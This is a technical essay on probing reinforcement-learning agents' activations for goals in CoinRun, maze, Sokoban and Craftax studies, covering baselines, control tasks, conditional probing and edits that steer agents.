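If a probe on an agent's activations predicts the agent's destination much better than a comparable probe on the raw observation, the probe probably relied on the network for part of the computation instead of working out the destination by itself. But an untrained network of the same shape might have helped the probe just as much, and a large gap does not show whether the probe follows the target or the proxy. To find out, the researcher needs to add an untrained network as a second baseline and compare target weights as well as accuracies.

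### What the screen already shows

The CoinRun screen shows where the coin is, so a probe that outputs the coin's position could be doing its own image recognition on activations that merely preserve a copy of the picture. Hewitt and Liang raised this worry about language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They asked whether a probe's high accuracy means that the activations encode linguistic structure or that the probe has "just learned the task". They pointed out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

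The CoinRun and maze agents have no memory, so their activations h are a fixed function of the current observation x. For any label Y, the data-processing inequality from information theory then gives

$$I(Y;h) \le I(Y;x)$$

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A network can lose information about the coin as it processes the image, but it can't create any. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply this result to the language model BERT. They prove that its activations contain no more information about a word's part of speech than the original sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, the amounts are exactly equal. Pimentel and colleagues therefore doubt that probing for such properties is well grounded at all.

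So when a probe does better on activations than on pixels, it has not found information that the pixels lack. It has found the information in a form that it can use more easily. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain the difference with an encrypted document. The encrypted and plain versions carry the same information about the document's topic, but someone without the key can use only the plain one. To measure usable information, they choose a set V of functions that the probe can compute, such as all linear functions, and define the uncertainty that remains about Y given an input R as

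$$H_V(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](Y)\right]$$

This is the average penalty for the best function in V when it predicts Y from R. The penalty can be lower for activations than for pixels because the network may have made the label easier to compute. If V contained every possible function, this advantage would disappear.

The format of the observation also affects the comparison. Suppose the agent receives a grid with a separate channel for coins, which has a 1 on the coin's square and 0 everywhere else. A linear probe on this grid can read the coin's column perfectly by giving each square a weight equal to its column number, so a probe on the activations could not do better. In an ordinary colour image, the coin shares its colours with other objects, so a linear probe on the image may do badly and a probe on the activations could do better. The same kind of agent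 could therefore pass the comparison in the image version of a game and fail it in the grid version.

### What memory changes

If an agent has memory, its activations at step t depend on all the observations it has received so far:

$$I(Y;h_t) \le I(Y;x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

If an agent has memory, its activations can contain information that the current observation lacks. For example, the agent may remember a coin that has scrolled off the screen, or which branch it chose at a junction. No probe on the current image could recover either, however flexible the probe.

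To test whether the activation probe's advantage comes from memory or computation, a researcher should therefore add a baseline trained on the recent history. If this baseline does as well as the activation probe, the network may only have stored its past inputs. If the baseline does worse, the network has probably also made the information easier to use.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* reports that the accuracy of linear probes for unstated subgoals rose from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through a six-layer transformer. Each layer of a transformer can bring in information from earlier time steps, so the rise could come from memory, computation or both. After 100,000 training steps, further training made the subgoals harder to read, so a probe's accuracy also depends on when the researcher stops training.

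### Did the probe memorise the answers?

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks test how well a probe can do by memorising. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word one of 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Knowing grammar doesn't help with random tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

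| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, with weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real task. It could also memorise most of the random tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, a common way to restrict a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs and units during training, did not reliably help.

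In a game, successive steps look alike, so a control that shuffles the labels step by step would be too easy to tell from the real task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a more suitable control that swaps the labels of whole sequences. In one of its tasks, a network tracks nested brackets. A probe using only the position in the sequence would be right 24.23% of the time. The control probes averaged between 24.15% and 24.32%, while the probes trained on the real labels reached 100%, so memorising can't explain their accuracy.

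Such a control would not show whether a probe follows the coin or the end of the level, because that requires a shuffle that holds the proxy fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control in language models. Its probes predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will work when patched (copied) into another run. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

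In CoinRun, the researcher could likewise group levels by where they end and shuffle the coin's position within each group. If the coin is always at the end of the level, every coin in a group is in the same place, so the shuffle changes nothing and the selectivity is zero. This would correctly indicate that the levels can't separate the coin from the end. She would need levels with moved coins to measure whether the probe distinguishes coin positions when the end stays fixed.

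#### Objections to control tasks

Hewitt and Liang assume that only the probe can learn a random assignment of labels, since the model has never seen it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts doubt on this. Its probe is a learned prompt that gets the language model to produce the tag. This probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on the real task, although other tests suggested that it added little capacity. The researchers concluded that random labels do not guarantee that the control accuracy comes from the probe alone. For a goal probe, low selectivity would therefore be a reason for caution but not proof that the probe had memorised its answers.

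Pimentel and colleagues object to preferring selective probes. They argue that, in information theory, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and activations encoding the answer. They recommend the most accurate probe available because it gives the closest estimate of the total information in the activations. This is right if the aim is to estimate that total. But in an agent without memory, the total can never exceed the information on the screen, so an overseer can't learn from it what the agent's network has computed. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need a more formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

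Usable information is one such definition. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) gives another, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels together with a description of the probe that predicts them. A probe that memorises many arbitrary answers needs a long description, which raises the total even when its predictions are accurate.

### What do the activations add to the observation?

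The simplest comparison subtracts the baseline's score from the score of the probe on the activations. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing:

$$\text{Perf}(\phi(X)) - \text{Perf}(B)$$

Here φ(X) stands for the activations, B for the baseline input, and Perf for a measure of performance such as accuracy. The difference can be misleading when the activations and the baseline contain different parts of the answer. Conditional probing gives the baseline input to both probes:

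$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B;0])$$

The first probe receives the baseline input and the activations. The second receives the baseline input and zeros in place of the activations. The difference in their performance shows how much the activations add beyond the baseline input.

In an invented example, a maze agent goes to the cheese in 500 mazes and to the corner in another 500. A probe on the observation predicts its choice correctly in 800 of the 1,000 mazes. The agent's activations contain a signal for the choice only in the 200 mazes the observation probe gets wrong. A probe on the activations alone would get those 200 right and about half of the other 800 by guessing, for a total of about 600. Baselined probing would give 60% − 80% = −20 percentage points, which makes the activations look less informative than the observation. A probe with both inputs could be right every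 time, so conditional probing would give 100% − 80% = +20 points.

Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this in real language models. In one model, baselined probing gave 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech in the first layer after the word embeddings and 0.16 bits in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, a drop half as large. In another model, RoBERTa, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available at the input was fading, while information derived from context lasted into deeper layers. An agent's later layers may similarly lose details of the picture but keep the destination computed from it.

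The baseline input B can be just part of the observation. For the maze network trained with cheese in the 5×5 region, B could be the position of the corner, which by the earlier estimate accounts for about 86% of the variation in the cheese's column. Conditional probing would then measure how much of the remaining 14% the activations explain. If the cheese had always been in the corner square, nothing would be left to explain, and the result would be zero whatever the network contained.

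### Sokoban: the agent has done the work

The Sokoban study *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* found a large gap between probes on the agent's activations and probes on the raw observation. For each square of the 8×8 board, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe chose from up, down, left, right and never.

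The agent has 32 activations per square in each of its three layers. A probe that reads one square of a layer needs 5 × 32 = 160 weights, and one that reads a 3×3 patch needs 1,440. Because "never" is correct for most squares, the researchers computed an F1 score for each of the five answers instead of plain accuracy. F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The results below are their published F1 scores averaged over the five answers.

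| Prediction | Squares the probe reads | Agent's activations, by layer | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's moves | 1 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's moves | 3×3 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box pushes | 1 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes | 3×3 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

The single-square baseline had little chance of scoring well, because the observation only assigns each square one of seven states, such as wall, box or empty. The baseline therefore has only 35 weights and can give at most seven different outputs. An empty square looks the same whether the agent will enter it from the left, from below or never, and the baseline never correctly predicted up, down or left. The agent's activations for the same square can contain information from the whole board, so part of the gap in scores comes from how much information each probe receives. Widening the input to 3×3 squares roughly doubled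 the baseline's scores, while the scores on the activations rose by less than 0.09. The baseline also gained more than the other probes from 5×5 and 7×7 patches.

Even so, these results are strong evidence that the probe isn't solving the puzzle. Finding a route for a box past walls and other boxes requires a search, and a weighted sum of 32 numbers can't perform one, so the activations must already contain most of the result.

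Another experiment with the same agent tested the effect of extra computation without new information. The researchers forced the agent to stand still for the first five steps of an episode, which gave it 15 rounds of internal computation while the board stayed the same. A probe on the current observation would have given the same answer throughout, but the F1 scores of the probes on the activations rose as the rounds went on. The network's computation was therefore making its future moves easier to read from the activations.

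The baseline also helped the researchers test whether the agent plans by storing a list of timed actions, such as "left in one step, up in two". They fitted probes with 10,240 weights to the whole board's activations to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes beat their baseline only slightly, although they had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes. The researchers concluded that the agent does not store its plan as such a list, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. They suggest that the small advantage comes from the information about squares, which gives some hint of the next actions.

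The probes for squares read a plan, but they don't show what the plan is for. The agent solved 97.3% of unseen levels of the kind it trained on, and in a solved level the route leads to the marked squares by definition. An agent pursuing a proxy for those squares could produce the same scores.

### Craftax: the baseline does just as well

Craftax is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which an agent earns rewards for achievements such as gathering resources, crafting tools and fighting monsters. Researchers trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters on it for a billion steps. They then fitted linear probes for several goals and subgoals that they thought the agent might be pursuing. The probes were highly accurate, but so were linear probes on the raw observation. The observation includes the agent's inventory, which often makes it clear what the agent should do next.

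Equal accuracy does not imply either of the researchers' conclusions: that the activations contain no information about goals beyond what is in the observation, and that the agent therefore does not appear to represent explicit goals.

If a probe on the raw observation scores as well as a probe on the activations, the activation probe's high score is no longer evidence that the agent has an explicit internal goal, but the observation probe's success is not evidence against one either. Suppose an agent has such a goal and sets it by a simple rule, which is to make a pickaxe if the inventory contains none. The activation probe could read the goal and the observation probe could learn the rule, so both would score highly. The two probes could also score equally well on an agent that has no explicit goal and reacts directly to its inventory.

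The activations may also add information even if the two probes are equally accurate. Two probes that are each right 90% of the time may be wrong on different steps, and a probe with both inputs could then do better than either. Conditional probing would test this directly. It would be particularly useful here because the agent's network can use past observations, so its activations could contain information missing from the current one.

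The researchers also failed to steer the agent with the probes' directions, which gives their view some separate support. They limit their claim about steering to the technique they used.

A more informative probe study would focus on moments when the observation doesn't determine the agent's next goal. For example, an agent might need both wood and food and be standing halfway between a tree and a cow. If it goes to each about half the time, a baseline that sees only the current observation can do no better than chance. If a probe on the activations could predict the choice before the agent moved, the network would contain information about the decision that isn't in the observation. This test needs an agent with memory, because without it identical observations produce identical activations, and any difference in what the agent does next comes from the random draw of its action.

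Pimentel and colleagues found a similar problem in language when they compared BERT's activations with a control that used only the word's identity. The activations gave a higher estimate of information about part of speech than the control did in only five of the eleven languages tested. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so context adds little. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that part-of-speech tagging isn't a very informative task for probes. Probing for a goal isn't very informative either if anyone can infer the goal from the inventory.

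### A maze task where every input scores the same

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* They studied agents whose input includes their goal, which is a place in a maze to reach. Other researchers have developed encodings of such goals that reflect how many steps away each place is. A natural way to judge an encoding is to fit a probe that predicts this distance.

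In one large maze, a non-linear probe scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on every input, including the goal's two raw coordinates, an untrained random transformation of the goal, and a code that a network had learned for the purpose. A simpler probe did better with a random 256-number code than with the raw coordinates. Probe scores like these can't show that one code represents distance better than another.

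Sakib and colleagues explain that because the maze is fixed, the goal's position determines its distance from every other position. Any encoding that gives each goal a different value therefore contains complete information about distance, and a strong enough probe can learn to extract it. A coin probe could have the same problem. If a layer preserves enough of the image to locate the coin, a flexible probe will find it, whether or not training caused the layer to preserve that information.

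To avoid this, the researchers used a fixed formula with no fitted weights. Their ideal code lists the goal's distance from a set of landmarks. They estimate how far the agent is from the goal by adding two distances for every landmark k and keeping the smallest total:

$$\hat{D} = \min_k \,(n_k + c_k)$$

Here n_k is the true distance between the agent and landmark k, and c_k is the code's value for the distance from that landmark to the goal. With exact values, each sum is the length of a route to the goal through one landmark, and the smallest sum is the true distance if some landmark lies on a shortest path. Estimates from a random code, whose numbers don't represent distances, had a correlation of only 0.004 with the true distances. The formula can't be trained to decode the random code, so it separates inputs that the probe could not.

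The quality of the code made little difference to the agents' success in this maze. With one training method, they succeeded in 30.0% of attempts when given exact distances, 32.2% with the learned code and 31.9% with the random one. Sakib and colleagues infer that the agents took little more from the code than which goal it stood for. However, the agents could use better distance information with a suitable architecture. When the researchers changed how the network combined the goal with the agent's own position, success rose to 63.2% with exact distances, compared with 36.1% with the learned code.

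### Why the test also needs an untrained network

An untrained network has random weights, but it still combines neighbouring pixels into many new features, some of which may make the coin's position easier for a linear probe to read. A probe on a trained network could therefore outperform a probe on the raw pixels for reasons unrelated to the network's training.

Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes to tag parts of speech from the activations of an untrained network and from the second layer of a trained language model called ELMo. Accuracy was 96.3% for the untrained network and 96.6% for the ELMo layer, so accuracy alone showed almost no benefit from training. The difference was larger in selectivity, measured using the control task, which was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network relied much more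 on recognising individual words. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, probes on the trained layer were also clearly more accurate, at 84.5% against 79.9%.

In Sokoban, an untrained network would have been a useful comparison for the single-square probes. Its random weights would also bring information from surrounding squares into each square's activations, which would reduce the unfair difference in the information available to the two probes. In a related test, the researchers saved copies of the agent during the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps and fitted new probes to each copy. The F1 scores mostly rose early in training and were still somewhat below those of the finished agent after 50 million steps. This suggests that training, and not just the network's design, made the plans readable. But the labels were each copy's own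 future moves, and a poor player's moves may be harder to predict, which could account for some of the increase.

A researcher can avoid this problem by giving both networks the same episodes. She runs the trained agent, records its observations and destinations, and feeds those observations to the untrained network, so that both probes have the same labels to predict. If the agent has memory, she must feed in the observations in their original order, from the start of each episode. She should repeat the comparison with several sets of random weights, ideally including the agent's initial weights.

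### Comparing the target weights

To tell whether a probe follows the coin or the end of the level, the researcher has to give these baselines the same test as the probe on the activations and compare the three target weights, because no baseline shows this by itself.

A baseline's target weight can be far from one half. Take the dish game from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, with its one channel for the cheese and six for the dish, and suppose a linear probe uses only these channels. On non-distinguishing levels all seven mark the same square, so a fitting method that penalises large weights will divide the reading equally among them. Once the cheese and dish are apart, the cheese accounts for one seventh of the reading:

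$$w = \frac{1}{1+6} \approx 0.14$$

A target weight of 0.14 in a probe on an agent's activations, too, would not be evidence that the agent had come to favour the dish. A weight of 0.5 would mean the network had made the cheese much more prominent than it was in the input. Ordinary images could have the same imbalance, because a tall end wall covers many more pixels than a coin does.

The table gives some possible results, with invented target weights.

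| Agent's activations | Raw observation | Untrained network | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The levels or the fitting method favour the proxy, and the result says nothing about this agent |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | The network's design makes the proxy more prominent, even without training |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Training made the proxy more prominent |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Training made the target more prominent, although the levels favour the proxy |
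| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | The target is more conspicuous on the screen, whatever the agent has learned |

When the weights are equal, as in the first row, the agent may still be pursuing the proxy, but the probe provides no evidence of it. The same is true of the equal accuracies in Craftax. The comparison also requires every probe to work. A linear probe on pixels may fail to find the shared position of the coin and wall even on non-distinguishing levels, and its target weight would then be meaningless. In that case, the untrained network has to be the main baseline. As in any comparison of target weights, the researcher must also prepare the inputs the same way for all three probes.

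The raw-observation baseline is especially useful in a study with many agents. If the researcher fits and tests it on one common set of episodes, its target weight is the same for every agent. She should also feed these episodes to every agent's network. The levels and the fitting method are then identical, so any difference between the agents' own target weights must come from their networks. If each agent played its own episodes, one that runs to the wall would produce different images from one that stops at the coin, and the probes might differ for that reason alone.

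## Does following the target show a goal, or only knowledge of where the target is?

A probe that follows the coin on distinguishing levels shows only that the network encodes the coin's position. The agent may not use that information. Researchers have redirected agents in mazes and in Sokoban by editing such information, so those agents do use it. But most of these edits could have worked by giving the agent a false belief about its surroundings, without changing its goal.

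### Belief or motive?

In their first online account of the maze work, the researchers treated channel 55, one of the 11 channels that follow the cheese, as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter asked why it wasn't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The belief has to change when the cheese moves, but the motive doesn't. Here, "belief" just means an internal state that varies with the cheese's location, and "motive" means whatever makes the agent approach it.

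One of the researchers replied that he counted changing the belief as part of changing the motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the computation that attracts the agent to a place in the maze, which is the cheese's location if there is any cheese. He expected every motivation to break down into mechanical steps that don't look like motivation. Another answer was that several channels mark the cheese, but each seems to start a slightly different computation that encourages pursuit under different conditions.

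The commenter agreed that motives must consist of simpler parts, but thought the distinction mattered for control. A false belief about the cheese has a predictable effect on a simple maze agent, but nobody could reliably predict how a given false belief would affect the behavior of an agent that makes complicated plans. The researcher agreed.

A small model makes the disagreement easier to test. Let b(x) be the strength of the network's cheese signal at place x, and let m(x) be how strongly the later layers turn a signal there into movement towards it. The pull of place x on the agent is then

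$$\text{pull}(x) = m(x)\,b(x)$$

If a researcher adds δ to the signal b, the pull changes by m(x)δ. An agent that knows where the cheese is but ignores it has m = 0, so the edit does nothing. An agent that avoids cheese has negative m, so the edit drives it away. Planting a false belief can therefore reveal a motive without changing it. To change the motive, the researcher would have to alter m, which should change the agent's response to cheese in many places while b stays accurate.

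### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels affect behaviour only by encoding the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

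The first figure needn't be close to 100% even if the channels carried only the cheese's location, because two locations can require the same first step and the agent often ignores distant cheese. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something else, as the researchers acknowledge.

Another measure gives a weaker result. Averaged over all the free squares in 30 mazes, the swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the new activations came from random mazes, and by 0.88%, about 70% as much, when they came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so only the cheese channels showed the expected difference. The researchers suspect that the cheese channels they picked have large effects in general. They also point out that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

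The swapped-in cheese also had the same limits as real cheese. The agent went to the swapped-in location when the activations came from a maze with cheese near the top right, but usually went towards the top-right corner when they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right. In the model, the swap changed the signal b but not m, so a belief about distant cheese had as little effect as distant cheese normally does.

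#### Editing a single number

The researchers also tried an edit that doesn't need a second maze. They set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese, but in other cases it ignored the edited location.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and multiplied the probabilities of all the actions on the direct path to it. Longer paths would always score lower on this product, so they took its t-th root, where t is the number of steps:

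$$P_{\text{path}} = \sqrt[t]{\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Here π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the agent takes the right action at step i. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695.

These figures are average probabilities per step, not success rates for whole paths. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete the path without a wrong or wasted step only about 1.3% of the time. Raising the probability to 0.695 would double that chance, to about 2.6%.

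Putting real cheese on the target square drew the agent there more often than either edit did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find. Another possible reason is that the edited channels conflicted with the rest of the layer, where nothing indicated any cheese. The edits also worked less well for squares further from the route to the top-right corner, although on average they made the agent more likely to reach a square at any distance.

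These results show that the agent uses the cheese location it stores. They don't show that channel 55 holds a goal, since a false belief about where the cheese is would redirect any agent that seeks cheese.

### Subtracting the cheese

The edits in channel 55 add imaginary cheese. To remove the influence of real cheese, the researchers ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the starting square both times. The difference between the two sets of activations is the "cheese vector":

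$$v = h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{no cheese}}$$

They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step the mouse took. At the starting square the result is trivial, because h_cheese − v is exactly h_no cheese, so the network computes what it would have computed without any cheese. Once the mouse moves, the activations change and the subtraction no longer cancels the cheese's effect exactly. In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector still substantially reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square.

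The vector could have weakened the agent's desire for cheese or hidden the cheese from it. Most of the evidence favours hiding:

- In several mazes, the agent behaved just as it did when the researchers took the cheese away, though not in all of them.
- A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A weaker desire should have reduced the pursuit of cheese everywhere.
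- Adding the vector didn't make the agent more likely to seek cheese. An agent that already sees the cheese may gain nothing from a stronger signal that it is there.

A commenter proposed also testing the subtraction at different layers of the network. Subtracting the cheese from the pixels would hide it, and so should subtracting it at any layer that is still decoding the image. The layer at which subtraction no longer hides the cheese would show where the network begins to plan its moves.

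#### The top-right vector

Turner, who supervised the maze project, built a second vector, this one for the top-right corner. It was the difference between the agent's activations in a maze and in the same maze with an extra corridor to the extreme top right. Adding it to the activations drew the agent to the corner, even in mazes where it had previously stopped short. The vector often worked in mazes with different walls. When he also subtracted the cheese vector, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

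Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. That would be a change of motive. But the two mazes differ in what the agent can see, so the vector might instead act like a false belief that an open corridor leads to the corner.

One of Turner's examples favours the second explanation. When a vector from a small maze was added in a large one, the agent went to the middle of the large maze. Small mazes occupy the middle of the image, so the vector may have marked that place on the screen. If the vector had made corners a higher priority, the agent should have gone to the large maze's own corner. But this is only one example, and in another maze the transferred vector seemed to make the agent tend to go up and then right.

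Subtracting the top-right vector had almost no effect, and Turner says he doesn't know why. If the vector simply controlled how much the agent wants the corner, subtracting it should have the opposite effect to adding it. The effect of adding it also didn't increase steadily with strength. In one maze, half the vector had a minor effect and the whole vector a strong one, but twenty times the vector made the agent much more likely to go down or left.

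#### The agent that doesn't want cheese

Turner also tried the cheese vector on the networks trained with other cheese regions. Judging by his own inspection of the action probabilities, it worked in nearly all the networks that go out of their way for cheese. The result was less clear for the network trained with cheese in a 2×2 region, because that network rarely pursues cheese. The network trained with cheese only in the corner square had no cheese-seeking for the vector to remove.

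The objection about belief and motive requires this comparison. If a probe could accurately read the cheese's position from that last network, but editing the position inside the network never changed where the agent went, the network would contain knowledge of the cheese without any motive to reach it. A further comparison would use an agent trained to avoid cheese. The same edit should draw the cheese-seeking agent toward the edited position and drive the cheese-avoiding agent away from it.

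### Changing the goal while the scene stays the same

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes a training scheme that can vary the agent's motive directly. Every level contains a purple key, a blue key and a key of some other colour, and picking up any key ends the episode. The agent gets a high reward for the purple key for a few rounds of training, then for the blue key, and the high reward keeps alternating between the two.

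A researcher could save one copy of the agent after a phase that rewards the purple key and another after a phase that rewards the blue key, check that each goes for the right key, and show both the same images. Both copies need to locate the keys, so their beliefs about where the keys are should be similar. Any activations that consistently differ are candidates for the motive. Copies from different points in training will also differ in many ways unrelated to colour, so the researcher should repeat the alternation. A difference that switches back whenever the reward does is much less likely to be a side effect.

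She could then transfer the difference from one copy to the other. If this edit changes the motive, the agent should switch colours wherever the keys are, and probes for the keys' positions should give the same readings as before. If the switch works only when the keys are in particular places, the edit probably changes what the agent perceives.

#### An agent that collects keys in order

The study of an agent with several targets shows how easily a change of belief can be mistaken for a change of goal. The agent plays Heist, a maze game where it must collect a blue, a green and a red key to open locks on the way to a gem. In training, it always needed the keys in that order. The researchers then tested it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

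They then added the same constant to every activation in a layer. When they added 4.8 in the fourth convolutional layer, the agent went for the green key 94% of the time, and when they subtracted 5.8, it went for the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around the maze.

The researchers suggest that the agent goes for the green key because it behaves as if it already had the blue one. In this network, strongly negative activations mark the regions that the agent still has to visit, and these activations rise towards zero as it collects each object. Adding a positive constant therefore makes the activations look like those from later in the game. This explanation doesn't involve a new goal, because the agent may still be following its rule of taking the keys in order. The explanation doesn't cover the red key, and the researchers are unsure why a negative constant makes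 the agent choose it.

A second experiment set activations to zero in chosen arms of the maze. The agent avoided those arms every time, whichever object they contained. The edit thus removed a sign that a place was worth visiting, rather than anything about the value of blue keys or gems. That sign is hard to classify as a belief or a motive, since "there is something to get here" combines a fact with a reason to go. Most of these results come from one saved copy of one agent. The researchers also caution that adding a constant may not work through the mechanism the agent normally uses to choose a target.

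### Sokoban: changing the plan but not the aim

A Sokoban agent has to settle on a route as well as a destination, and researchers have edited the route. The probes in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* have a list of weights w_k for every possible answer, such as "the agent will step onto this square from the left". To make the network represent that answer for square (x, y), the researchers added the weights to the activations for the square:

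$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. They wrote "never" onto squares along the short route and a direction onto the start of the long one, and counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with weights from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type.

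| Edited route | Weights used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's | Random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's | Random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between random probes. Disturbing the squares on the short route is evidently sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The trained probes did far better in most cases, so the agent uses the plan they read.

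After a successful edit, all the boxes still ended up on marked squares. The edit changed how the agent solved the level but not what it was trying to achieve. Like the probe scores, the edit doesn't show whether the agent's goal involves the marked squares themselves or a proxy for them. An edited plan is closer to a changed intention than to a false belief about the board, because the agent is still right about where the walls and boxes are. A person can also change her intention without changing what she ultimately wants.

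#### The edit that should have changed the target

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports a harder test on difficult levels from the standard collection. Its researchers chose the smallest change to the activations h that would raise the probe's output to a set value α:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Here p is the probe's list of weights. For probes with several possible directions, the researchers also set the outputs for the other answers to zero. They measured how often the agent's behaviour changed to match the edit. The "best case" column counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives they tried worked.

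| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect of edit | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target square | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The last row matters most for goal probes. Editing along the direction of the "Next-Target" probe almost never redirected the agent. Editing along the direction of the probe for box directions had a strong causal effect, but edits tended to fail when they would push a box into an obvious dead end.

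The network may still have an internal target despite the weak effect. The Next-Target probe was the least accurate of the four, so its weights may be a poor guide to how the network represents the target. The researchers also edited activations only at the current square of the box, target or agent. Activations at other squares still contained the old plan, and this conflict may have weakened the edit's effect.

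Edits to the agent's own direction succeeded at least 90% of the time in one of the two Sokoban studies and 7.1% of the time in the other, but the studies used different tests. The first edited many squares in levels designed to have two workable routes and judged the whole episode. The second edited single squares in hard levels, where most alternatives are bad moves. An edit may be able to make the agent choose one good plan over another without being able to make it follow a poor one.

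When the researchers stopped forcing a suboptimal plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. An agent with a persistent aim should behave this way, whatever the aim is. But the researchers point out that the old plan left on the unedited squares could produce the same recovery.

### Craftax: changing the weights

In Craftax, steering with the probes' directions failed, perhaps because those probes had never found anything the agent uses.

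In *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, the researcher then changed the network's weights instead, with more success. The procedure had three steps:

1. Continue training a copy of the agent for 50 million steps with a new reward, such as a reward only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights.
2. Find the weights that changed most.
3. Copy only those weights into the original agent, and measure how well it now earns the new reward over 1,000 episodes.

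Copying 500 to 50,000 of the retrained agent's 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) into the original agent was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained one. The rewarded tasks included hunting four kinds of creature, gathering materials, crafting torches or arrows, and placing stone on water or lava. Copying the weights for two goals at once mostly produced an agent that pursued both.

These edits are more likely to have changed the agent's motive than the edits in the maze. Copying the weights doesn't make the agent see a cow that isn't there, and the agent keeps hunting cows over whole episodes in worlds it hasn't seen before. In the small model, the edit appears to have changed m. But the retrained agent could also have become better at hunting, and reward alone doesn't distinguish a stronger motive from a better skill. Counting how often the agent turns towards a cow when something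 else valuable is equally close would help tell them apart.

The small number of weights also does not show that the original agent kept a goal in them. The researcher found the weights by training on the desired behaviour, so the result shows only that a small change is enough to produce that behaviour. A control would retrain the agent to do something that nobody would call one of its goals, such as walking in circles. If that took equally few weights, the finding would be about retraining in general.

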